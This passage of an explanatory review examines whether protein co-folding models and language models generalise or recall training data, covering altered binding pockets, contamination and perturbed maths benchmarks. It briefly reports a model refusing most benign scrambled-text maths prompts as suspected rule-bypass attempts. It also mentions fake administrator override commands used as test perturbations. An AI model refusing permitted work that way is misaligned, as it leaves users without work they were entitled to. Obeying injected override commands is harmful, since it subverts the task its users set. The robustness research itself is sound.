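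The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because in the simulation ATP could still bind to the protein's backbone. The results of the other two changes are stronger evidence. In some of the predicted structures, ATP and the protein occupied the same space.

Masters and colleagues then made similar changes in 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Where its confidence was above 80 out of 100, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the mutations, 42% to 52% were still in their original pose, depending on the type of change. The mutations therefore had some effect, but less than destroying the pocket should have. Nobody simulated these 285 complexes, so it is unclear how many of the ligands should have left the pocket.

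Changing the ligand gave mixed results. Glucose binds to one enzyme through hydrogen bonds, which the researchers blocked by adding methyl groups one at a time. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 left it close by even after every position was blocked. Chai-1 expelled it after the first methyl group. The researchers treat Chai-1's result as the expected response, but in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the altered molecule partly out of the pocket, and the other two models hardly moved it.

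The study's published *Peer Review File* contains several objections. One reviewer pointed out that developers built these models for proteins and ligands known to bind. Their predictions of where a ligand binds therefore presuppose that it does bind. Another noted that the models' confidence was lower for the altered CDK2 complexes, so a careful user might have rejected those predictions. Masters and colleagues replied that in the larger set, how often the ligand stayed in place was largely independent of the models' confidence.

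The alignment of related sequences is a more serious complication. Mutating one protein does not change its natural relatives, which still have intact pockets. Masters and colleagues think the search for relatives probably returned the same sequences as before, so a model received one altered sequence alongside many unaltered ones. If so, keeping the ligand in place shows that the model gave too little weight to the atoms in the pocket, but not that it had memorised the complex.

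A test on the enzyme MEK1 supports this distinction. None of the four models had trained on the structure of MEK1 bound to the test inhibitor. Three placed the inhibitor correctly and kept it there through all three changes to the pocket. They could not have recalled that exact structure, but they could have learned from related enzymes that such ligands sit in the ATP pocket.

Proteins with 11 phenylalanines in the pocket are also out of distribution, so the alteration itself could make a model's predictions unreliable. That would more likely produce erratic poses than the original one, so it is a poor explanation for the ligands that stayed, but it could explain some of those that moved. A useful control would be to mutate 11 amino acids far from the pocket. If ligands moved just as often, the drop from 78% would not be a response to the damaged pocket.

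Quick methods that use physical formulas also failed on these altered complexes. In their reply to the reviewers, Masters and colleagues report that an energy calculation gave ATP stronger binding in the phenylalanine-filled pocket than in the natural one (−236 against −194 kilojoules per mole). A docking program also placed ATP within 2.3 Å of its original pose. Both methods started from structures that a co-folding model had built around the ligand, so there was already room for it.

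### New ligands for a viral protein

The most favourable evidence comes from Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, had measured the structures of 551 ligands in Mac1's pocket while developing antiviral drugs, and had not published them. They used the 489 that were clear enough:

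| Method | Poses within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | About 70% |
| Chai-1 | About 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (physics-based docking) | 40% |

The docking program received a structure of Mac1 with an earlier inhibitor in the pocket and treated the protein as rigid. The co-folding models did better, although they received only the protein's sequence, the ligand and their usual alignments.

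Kim and colleagues then compared each ligand with the most similar one in the training data. One of their measures is the number of small fragments found in both molecules divided by the number found in either. If the molecules have 30 and 40 fragments and share 14, their similarity is 14/56, or 0.25. Chemists usually regard molecules that score below about 0.35 as having different basic frameworks. AlphaFold 3's errors had no meaningful relationship with this measure or with the size of the largest piece the molecules had in common. It placed some very unfamiliar ligands to within 1 Å.

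AlphaFold 3's predictions of the protein's shape were less accurate. In 20 of the measured complexes, a loop beside the pocket had moved by about 8 Å, leaving the pocket open. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these open states, though it still placed the ligands well. In 19 others, part of the protein's backbone had twisted. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists and eight that were not there. Contacts with neighbouring molecules in the crystal may have helped hold the protein in these shapes, so the test is imperfect. But as with fold-switching proteins, the model tended to predict the usual shape. If it had calculated the pose from the forces in the pocket, it should have placed the ligands less accurately when it got the pocket wrong.

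The researchers also tested whether the models could tell real ligands from molecules that do not bind, using lists of promising candidates from three large docking searches. The scores are AUROCs:

| Target | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength | Docking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.561 | 0.838 | 0.788 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.605 | 0.681 | 0.765 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.464 | About 0.71 | About 0.71 |

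AlphaFold 3's confidence was of little use here, which fits the reviewer's point that its developers did not design it to decide whether a molecule binds. Boltz-2's separate component for predicting binding strength did about as well as docking overall. Docking had an advantage because the researchers had used it to choose these molecules.

### What makes a complex familiar?

Škrinjar's and Kim's results may conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemistry, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared their poses. Two ligands with few fragments in common can sit in a pocket in nearly the same way. If their pose overlap is 0.8 and 95% of the pocket lines up, their similarity score in Runs N' Poses is 76, even if their fragment similarity is only 0.2.

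Many of the Mac1 ligands probably fit this description. They make several of the same contacts with the protein, and most belong to one of four chemical groups. The team had also released up to 326 earlier Mac1 ligands before the models' training cutoffs. The models Škrinjar tested often failed in familiar pockets, so a familiar pocket is not a sufficient explanation. The poses would have to be familiar too. Calculating the Runs N' Poses similarity for the 489 complexes would test whether they were.

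Recall does not easily explain Boltz-2's result. Boltz-2 had a later training cutoff than AlphaFold 3, so it could have trained on more Mac1 structures, yet it placed fewer ligands correctly. Other differences between the models must also affect how well they place ligands.

Chemical similarity was also a poor guide in a study of less familiar proteins. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) ran Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a major class of drug targets, from receptor families absent from the model's training data. Boltz-1x predicted the core of the receptors accurately, because even distantly related receptors share the same fold. But its top-ranked ligand pose was within 2.5 Å of the measured one in only 37% of cases. It often put ligands that bind elsewhere on the receptor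 into the usual pocket.

Pose accuracy showed no clear trend with how similar the receptor's sequence or the ligand's chemistry was to the training data. The researchers then ran Boltz-2, which had trained on 73 of the 253 complexes. Most of its improvement over Boltz-1x was on those 73, and the two models did not differ significantly on the other 180. This comparison resembles a retraining test and is good evidence that success on some complexes depends on having trained on them. The test is imperfect because the two models differ in more than their training data.

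In 84 cases, Boltz-1x put the molecule in roughly the right place but in the wrong pose. Physics-based docking, starting from the predicted receptor, ranked a correct pose in its top five in 45 of them. The predicted receptor was therefore often accurate enough for docking to find a correct pose that the network had missed. The study comes largely from Schrödinger, a company that sells this docking software.

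### Binding strength and protein families

Drug developers also want to know how strongly a ligand binds, which is called its affinity. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE: Measuring Interpolation and Redundancy in Affinity GEneralization*, tested whether affinity predictions depend on familiar proteins or familiar ligands. The benchmark shares its name with the study of missing medical images but is unrelated to it. For each protein, they counted the structures from the same family in PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured affinities. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured affinity, using the same range of affinities for each family size:

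| Structures in the family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 2–5 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 6–20 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 21–80 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 81–300 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 301 or more | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Nesso-1 and Boltz-2 are co-folding models that predict affinity. The simple model received only the ligand's fragments and the protein's overall mix of amino acids, and the researchers always tested it on families it had not trained on. It did better than both co-folding models on small families and much worse on large ones.

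Nesso-1's accuracy did not rise with ligand similarity. In small families, it was more accurate on unfamiliar ligands than on familiar ones. This could help explain the Mac1 result, since Mac1 had many known structures, but the comparison is indirect because predicting affinity is a different task from predicting a pose.

A model can predict affinity well by recognising the protein alone, because some protein families tend to have ligands that bind more strongly than others. A model that ignored the ligand reached a correlation of about 0.64 when the researchers split the complexes at random, slightly above Nesso-1's overall 0.59. The protein-only model's correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33 when they held out whole protein families.

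That shortcut can't fully explain Nesso-1's predictions. Within large families, where recognising the protein doesn't help, its predictions still had a correlation of 0.54 with the measured affinities. Within families of two to five structures, the correlation was about zero. Nesso-1 had therefore learned something about which ligands bind more strongly, but only in well-studied families.

The number of known structures is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Researchers may study a family more because its proteins are easier to work with, and the training data of some models are not public. Boltz-2's figures are also uncertain because the researchers only had enough computing power to run it on 583 complexes.

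A separate experiment on poses shows that some failures on unfamiliar proteins come from missing input. The researchers ran Boltz-2 without an alignment on 50 complexes from large families and 50 whose protein was the only member of its family in PDBbind. It placed 66% of the ligands correctly in the first group and 2% in the second. With an alignment, the first figure stayed at 66% and the second rose to 46%.

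All these complexes date from 2019 or earlier, so Boltz-2's training data could have included them. If it did, training on a single example of a family was rarely enough for the model to reproduce that example from its sequence. In large families, the model did as well without the alignment as with it, which suggests that it had already learned those proteins' shapes.

### Sampling what Boltz-2 has learned

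Most benchmarks evaluate one predicted structure, or the best few. A real protein moves between several structures, and physics determines how much time it spends in each. A co-folding model also produces different structures from different random starting points. If the model has learned the physics, it should produce each structure about as often as that structure occurs in nature.

Rare structures make this hard to check, because one that appears once in 100,000 runs takes about 100,000 runs to find. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, found a faster way to sample Boltz-2:

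1. Take a finished run and return to one of its intermediate steps.
2. Change the random numbers slightly from that step on, and generate a new structure.
3. Accept the new structure with probability min(1, e^(V(old) − V(new))), where V is a penalty that grows for kinds of structure the search has already visited often.
4. Repeat many times, then correct for the penalty to recover how often Boltz-2 itself would produce each structure.

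The best sign of learned physics came from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that helps build other proteins. The training data contained its compact and open forms, but in 0.018% of cases Boltz-2 also produced a half-open form that was not in the data. A standard set of formulas for the forces between atoms gave this form a lower energy than similar forms, which suggests that it could be stable. A second set of formulas did not, so the support is only partial.

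In another test, Boltz-2 placed a ligand in the main pocket of the enzyme p38α. When Hasyim added a second ligand that competes for that pocket, the model moved the first one to a different pocket, as happens in experiments. A model that uses physics could respond this way, but so could one that recalls known structures, because the training data included structures of p38α with ligands in both pockets.

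Boltz-2 was much worse at predicting how often structures occur. Chignolin, a tiny protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 predicted the unfolded form in only 0.0025% of cases. At room temperature, this means Boltz-2 overestimated the stability of the folded form by about 6 kilocalories per mole. It also almost never produced the open form of EF-Tu with the molecule GDP attached, although experimenters have measured that form.

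It also produced a second pose for the MEK1 inhibitor in 7.9% of cases, but the force calculation did not support it. This pose puts a polar group of the inhibitor where about two-thirds of MEK1 structures with natural ligands also have a polar group. Hasyim suspects that the model copied this position from its training data.

Hasyim then turned the similarity measure from Runs N' Poses to a new use. Škrinjar and colleagues had calculated it once for each complex, from the measured pose. Hasyim calculated it for every pose that Boltz-2 generated, to see whether the model moved ligands towards familiar positions. Three complexes from after the training cutoff gave three different results:

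| Complex | Correct pose | Poses that Boltz-2 generated |
|---|---|---|
| 8A3A | Very similar to a training pose | Almost always correct |
| 8CJG | Unlike any training pose | Correct in 74% of cases |
| 8C3U | Unlike any training pose | Never correct, and several times more similar to training poses than the correct one |

The model's success on 8A3A could come from recall or from physics. On 8CJG, it found the right pose without a similar example to copy, which counts against recall. However, it often generated the mirror image of part of the ligand. On 8C3U, it chose familiar-looking poses at least 20 Å from the right place. Hasyim picked these complexes to cover a range of similarities, so they do not show how common each result is.

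### Does the design make physics hard to learn?

Co-folding models may lack physics because their training data contain too few examples, or because their design makes physical rules hard to learn. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) investigates the design by evaluating Boltz-1 as a different kind of network, one that predicts the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. Boltz-1 did worse than it should have if its design suited this task.

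The problem is that Boltz-1 encodes distances in a way that does not support accurate learning of energies. Physical forces depend strongly on distance. Two opposite charges attract each other four times as strongly at 3 Å as at 6 Å, if nothing else changes. Boltz-1 encodes distances in the pair bias, a number for each pair of atoms or groups of atoms that raises or lowers how much the attention layers use information from one when processing the other. A revised encoding improved the model significantly.

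This makes it less likely that more data alone would be enough, and it fits Boltz-2's failure to improve on unfamiliar poses. But the experiment measured how well the network learned energies. To show that the new encoding helps with drug binding, a co-folding model that uses it would have to beat the original on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, with both trained on the same data.

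## Do language models still solve mathematics problems when the problems are altered?

The right answer to an altered mathematics problem is easier to determine than a drug's pose in an altered binding pocket. But mathematics problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a test problem may already be in a language model's training data.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its problems, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems. They may also fine-tune a model on question-and-answer collections that resemble the test, or deliberately add test items to the training data to raise the score.

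Outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its answers. Reddy M and Karmakar took 513 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, hid one wrong option in each and asked six models to fill it in. Five of the models reproduced the hidden option word for word for 13% to 21% of the questions. That would be surprising if they had not been trained on the questions, though some wrong options are easy to guess, such as 16 when the visible options are 2, 4 and 8.

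A model may solve a problem from its training data without relying on having seen it, just as a classifier may ignore a marker in its training scans. Altering the problem tests this more directly.

### Five ways to alter one problem

A school problem might read, "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19.

| Alteration | Altered problem | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer |
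|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Maya buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 9. | 47 | 19, the old answer |
| New wording | A farmer fills 4 cartons with 6 eggs each, then sells 5 eggs. How many are left? | 19 | None |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus "Three of the pencils are shorter than the rest." | 19 | 16, from subtracting the three |
| Changed condition | What is the smallest number of boxes of 6 Maya can buy so that, after giving away 5 pencils, she can share the rest equally among 7 friends? | 2 | 19, from the old method |
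| Scrambled presentation | left? have she does pencils many How 5. away gives and pencils 6 of boxes 4 buys Maya | 19 | None |

Changing the numbers or conditions is the best test for recall, because it makes a memorised answer wrong. The other three alterations leave the answer at 19, so a model that recognises the problem can still answer from memory. A wrong answer to the scrambled version may only mean that the model failed to unscramble it.

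### School problems with new numbers

Much of this research starts from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school problems published in 2021. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which suggests that these models had partly memorised GSM8K.

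Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic in the same year. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell for the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models, all with openly available weights. After allowing for some templates being harder than others, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem containing 20 and 40 scores 1.3 + 1.6 = 2.9, while one containing 240 and 480 scores 2.4 + 2.7 =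 5.1. Once they accounted for this score, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The remaining cases had different likely causes. The small model Phi-2 no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it could probably set up the problems but not always calculate the result. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data.

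A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 original problems has a standard error of 4 points, so a significance test could easily miss a drop of a few points. The reanalysis weakens the general claim about language models, but it doesn't show that the drops were zero.

Newer models lose very little on GSM-Symbolic. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, compared accuracy on GSM8K with accuracy on several altered versions. The figures are changes in percentage points:

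| Model | Paraphrased | GSM-Symbolic | New story, same calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| Grok 3 | +1.0 | −0.8 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.1 | −3.4 | −6.8 |

The last column is for problems rewritten to change the situation but keep the numbers and the answer. For example, a problem about the spread of a plague might become one about a rumour. GPT-5 scored 7.6 points lower on problems that combined a new story with GSM-Symbolic's new numbers.

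Part of these larger drops comes from how the researchers selected the problems. They gave each rewrite to three other models. If all three got it right or all three got it wrong, the researchers kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. The filter therefore removed many easy problems. Suppose that 90% of rewrites are easy, with 99% accuracy, and 10% are hard, with 59% accuracy. Overall accuracy is then 95%. If the filter removes two-thirds of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, accuracy falls to 89%, even though rewriting made no problem harder. The effect of rewriting alone is probably smaller than the drops in the table.

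### Irrelevant sentences and impossible questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to the problems. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). This result became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Stronger models do much better on altered problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 altered ones. Golsefid increased the severity of each kind of alteration in steps, and counted a model as collapsing if its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse when irrelevant material or padding was added, but GPT-4o mini did, so the old weakness remains in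 some smaller models.

The performance of all four models collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. These ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a fake administrator's command to override the task. A model that obeys such a command fails the test but may still be able to solve the problem, since developers also train models to follow instructions.

The models also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible. But they reliably objected when essential information was missing. A model that had learned when a calculation applies should object in both cases, so the failure on impossible premises is better evidence of a missing principle than the response to fake commands.

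### When the old method no longer works

In 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced MATH-Perturb, which alters the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) explains that the simple alterations leave the solution method unchanged, while the hard ones make the original method fail. On the hard versions, o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes applied the original method without checking that it still worked.

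Those errors are good evidence that the models had learned methods without learning when to use them. The overall drop in performance is weaker evidence, because a problem that needs a new method may be harder even for someone who has never seen the original.

*RIDE* (2025) rewrites problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME, to make them harder. Models lost an average of 21.7% of their original accuracy, and even GPT-5 declined. Because the new problems were harder, the drop is only weak evidence that models had relied on recall to solve the originals. Some scores also depend on very few problems. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 26.7% to 10.0%, a relative drop of 62.5%, but there were only 30 problems, so it solved three instead of eight.

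### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Another way to alter a problem is to make it larger while keeping its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles. They tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

The most discussed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero with about 8 disks or more. As the puzzles approached this size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm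 did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models were hitting limits on the length of their answers. Some replies described the pattern and then stopped to avoid becoming too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

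The hard limit on length cannot explain the failures at 8 disks. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so the full answer takes roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. He acknowledges that the limit would not matter until about 12 disks, and suggests that the models ended their answers early rather than being cut off. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also ran the puzzle with up to 8 disks, and no answer was cut off.

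A small, constant error rate could produce much of the apparent collapse. One wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, just as one wrong digit did in the scoring of long sums:

| Disks | Moves | No errors, if 99% of moves are right | No errors, if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between 5 and 8 disks, even though it followed the rule equally well throughout. Accumulated errors would also explain why having the algorithm did not help, since the difficulty would lie in carrying it out. They would not explain why the models wrote less reasoning for larger puzzles.

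The programs are also inconclusive, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could write the solution from memory. A better test would be to change one of the puzzle's rules and ask for a program that solves the new version.

The other dispute was about the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the larger versions, but the puzzle has no solution with that boat and more than five pairs. They therefore marked models wrong for not solving versions that have no solution.

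This objection is correct, but it doesn't explain every failure. River Crossing with three pairs and a two-seat boat can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that River Crossing solutions are rarer in training text than Tower of Hanoi solutions, which would make this a failure on unfamiliar problems.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, but this only requires repeating a simple loop, in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, for a total of 197 crossings. Its lowest success rates were with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results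 do not show where current models would fail.

### Scrambled competition problems

The most detailed recent test of presentation is Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They altered the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American high-school competition, in 13 ways:

| Kind of alteration | Versions |
|---|---|
| Substituted words | Added double negatives; words replaced by their opposites, with a key; terms wrapped in labels, with a key |
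| Two problems mixed together | Alternating lines, words or characters |
| Reversed text | Order of sentences, order of words, or characters within each word |
| Text laid out in a grid | A zigzag, the edge of a rectangle, horizontal rows in alternating directions, or vertical columns in alternating directions |

Every alteration is reversible, and the prompt explained how to undo it wherever that was necessary. The mathematics stayed the same. The researchers tested eight models, with 8 attempts per problem for the commercial ones and 16 for the open ones, and reported these average drops in accuracy:

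| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's result has a different cause from the others. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating characters, so the result does not show whether it could have solved those problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat these prompts as attempts to bypass its rules.

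The open models had more trouble reading the text. Scattering a word's characters breaks up the tokens that language models normally process. Qwen3 scored 0% on some of these versions. Gemini's score on the 2024 problems also depended on the direction of the text, falling from 99% when the text ran along horizontal rows to 65% when it ran up and down columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from decoding the text.

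Some models may also have failed because they ran out of tokens. The limit was about 32,000, and the researchers counted any answer that reached it as wrong. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle version and got every answer wrong.

A small drop on this benchmark doesn't rule out contamination. Once a model has unscrambled the text, it has the original AIME problem and could recall the answer if that problem was in its training data. GPT-5.4's result is good evidence that the model does not depend on the usual presentation, but it reveals little about how the model then finds the answer.

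Typing errors can be more damaging than elaborate scrambling. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's scores in thinking mode by 14.7 points on average, and school mathematics was the most vulnerable task. The same model dropped only 3% on the scrambled problems. One likely reason for the difference is that a reader can undo the scrambling exactly, whereas a wrong letter may destroy information. Golikov and colleagues also used the highest reasoning setting and explained the alterations. In *Brittlebench* (2026), small changes to words and spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score across several benchmarks by between 0.2 and 6.5 points, from 78.6%.

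### Controls for a drop in accuracy

A drop can reflect lost recall, but also a harder problem, a misreading or an unfamiliar format. To separate these, researchers need new problems that are as hard as the old ones, and they need to alter both sets in the same way. Suppose a model gets these invented scores:

| | Usual format | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Old problems, possibly seen in training | 90% | 70% |
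| New problems of equal difficulty | 78% | 62% |

Scrambling lowers the model's score by 20 points on the old problems and by 16 points on new problems, which the model cannot have seen, so at most about 4 of the 20 points come from losing access to stored answers. The 12-point gap between old and new problems in the usual format is better evidence of recall. The gap is still 8 points after scrambling, which suggests that the model often recognises the old problems anyway.

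Shojaee and colleagues used human results to compare the difficulty of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, but the models scored lower. Contamination of the training data with the 2024 problems would explain this reversal, although the people who sat the exam may also have differed in ability between the years.

*MemoReason* (2026) builds factual and fictitious versions of a text and its questions from the same templates, so the structure of the document and the logic of each question stay fixed.

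A model that had memorised the original wording of a problem would often answer the original correctly and fail on its paraphrases. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found few such cases across several benchmarks, and different alterations acted much like random noise. This suggests that memorised wording is not the main cause of the drops, but a model that had memorised the content of a problem would also answer the paraphrases correctly.

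New competitions provide problems that did not exist during training. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Stored answers are a very poor explanation for this score, though the model may have seen the necessary methods in training.

### Learning theorems or learning examples

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, lets researchers compare more directly what models learn. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, looked for two kinds of error in small models. In the first, a model applies a theorem without checking its conditions. The researchers asked whether Pythagoras's theorem applied to a triangle and varied one of its angles. The right answer is "yes" only at 90°, but the models leaned towards "yes" at other angles too, especially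 if the question contained the misleading words "right angle". The questions are well matched because only the angle and the keyword change.

In the second kind of error, a model uses the right theorem but applies its conclusion to the wrong object. For example, a tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius at the point where they meet. The models associated "tangent" with 90° but often assigned the right angle to the wrong pair of lines. Ordinary fine-tuning on problems with solutions made this worse.

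The researchers then rewrote the training material. For each theorem, they stated its conditions, explained how its terms map onto the objects in a problem, and described how to draw the conclusion. They also included counterexamples and chains of two to five theorems. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the problems and solutions from which they had extracted the theorems:

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Problems and solutions | Theorems |
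|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM1k | 56.3% | 39.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM1k | 73.9% | 64.2% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM1k | 39.9% | 26.7% | 41.4% |

MATH-500 contains held-out competition problems, and GSM1k is the set of new school problems from 2024. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores in five of the six rows, while training on theorems raised all six. There were exceptions on other tests, such as LiveBench, where Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better after ordinary fine-tuning (45.4% against 42.4%).

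Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning fails to generalise when models memorise the wrong things. The results fit that view, but the theorem material also contained explanations and counterexamples that the ordinary solutions lacked, and these may have helped as much as the focus on rules. Ordinary fine-tuning may also have taught the models to write out less of their working, which would lower their scores without changing which theorems they knew. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

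### What researchers have found inside the models

Most studies of altered problems examine only the answers, but some also examine what happens inside the model. Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. This removed the need to decode anything, yet all the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. While the models worked on the last problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers still went to the earlier ones. This could explain the errors, but the researchers did not block that attention to see whether accuracy recovered.

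*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B relies on a small set of neurons to do simple sums, each following a narrow heuristic. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it has a certain last digit. Each raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the most support overall. Disabling the neurons relevant to a particular sum made the model more likely to get it wrong.

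Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models of similar size represent a number as a point on a helix. As the number increases, the point moves along the helix's length while going around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models appear to add by combining angles, much like the small network trained on clock arithmetic. Replacing parts of the models' internal activity with values from a fitted helix preserved much of their ability to add, which suggests they use this representation.

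The two accounts may describe the same calculation at different levels. For example, to add 36 and 47 on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, a model would add their angles, 216° and 252°. The total is 468°, or 108° after a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 3. A neuron that responds near 108° is therefore also a "last digit is 3" heuristic. If another neuron supports answers between 80 and 89, the only answer that fits both is 83. So a model can use a general representation of numbers and still read the answer from it with many narrow rules. Neither study shows how a model given a story problem works out which numbers to add.

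In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced particular answers from two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Their method approximates, without retraining the model, how an answer would change if a document had more or less weight in training.

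For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. They often showed how to carry out the procedure, in a formula, a worked example or computer code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type with different numbers.

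This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures from these documents instead of storing the answers. It is not conclusive, because 5 million documents are a small part of the training data and the answers could have been elsewhere in it. A procedure learned this way should also work with new numbers. But a model may not have learned when the procedure applies, and could still use it on a problem where it no longer works, as models did on MATH-Perturb.

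## What do AI proofs of open problems show about generalisation?

An altered exam problem still has a published original, but an open problem has no published solution. In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. The argument that this required generalisation is short:

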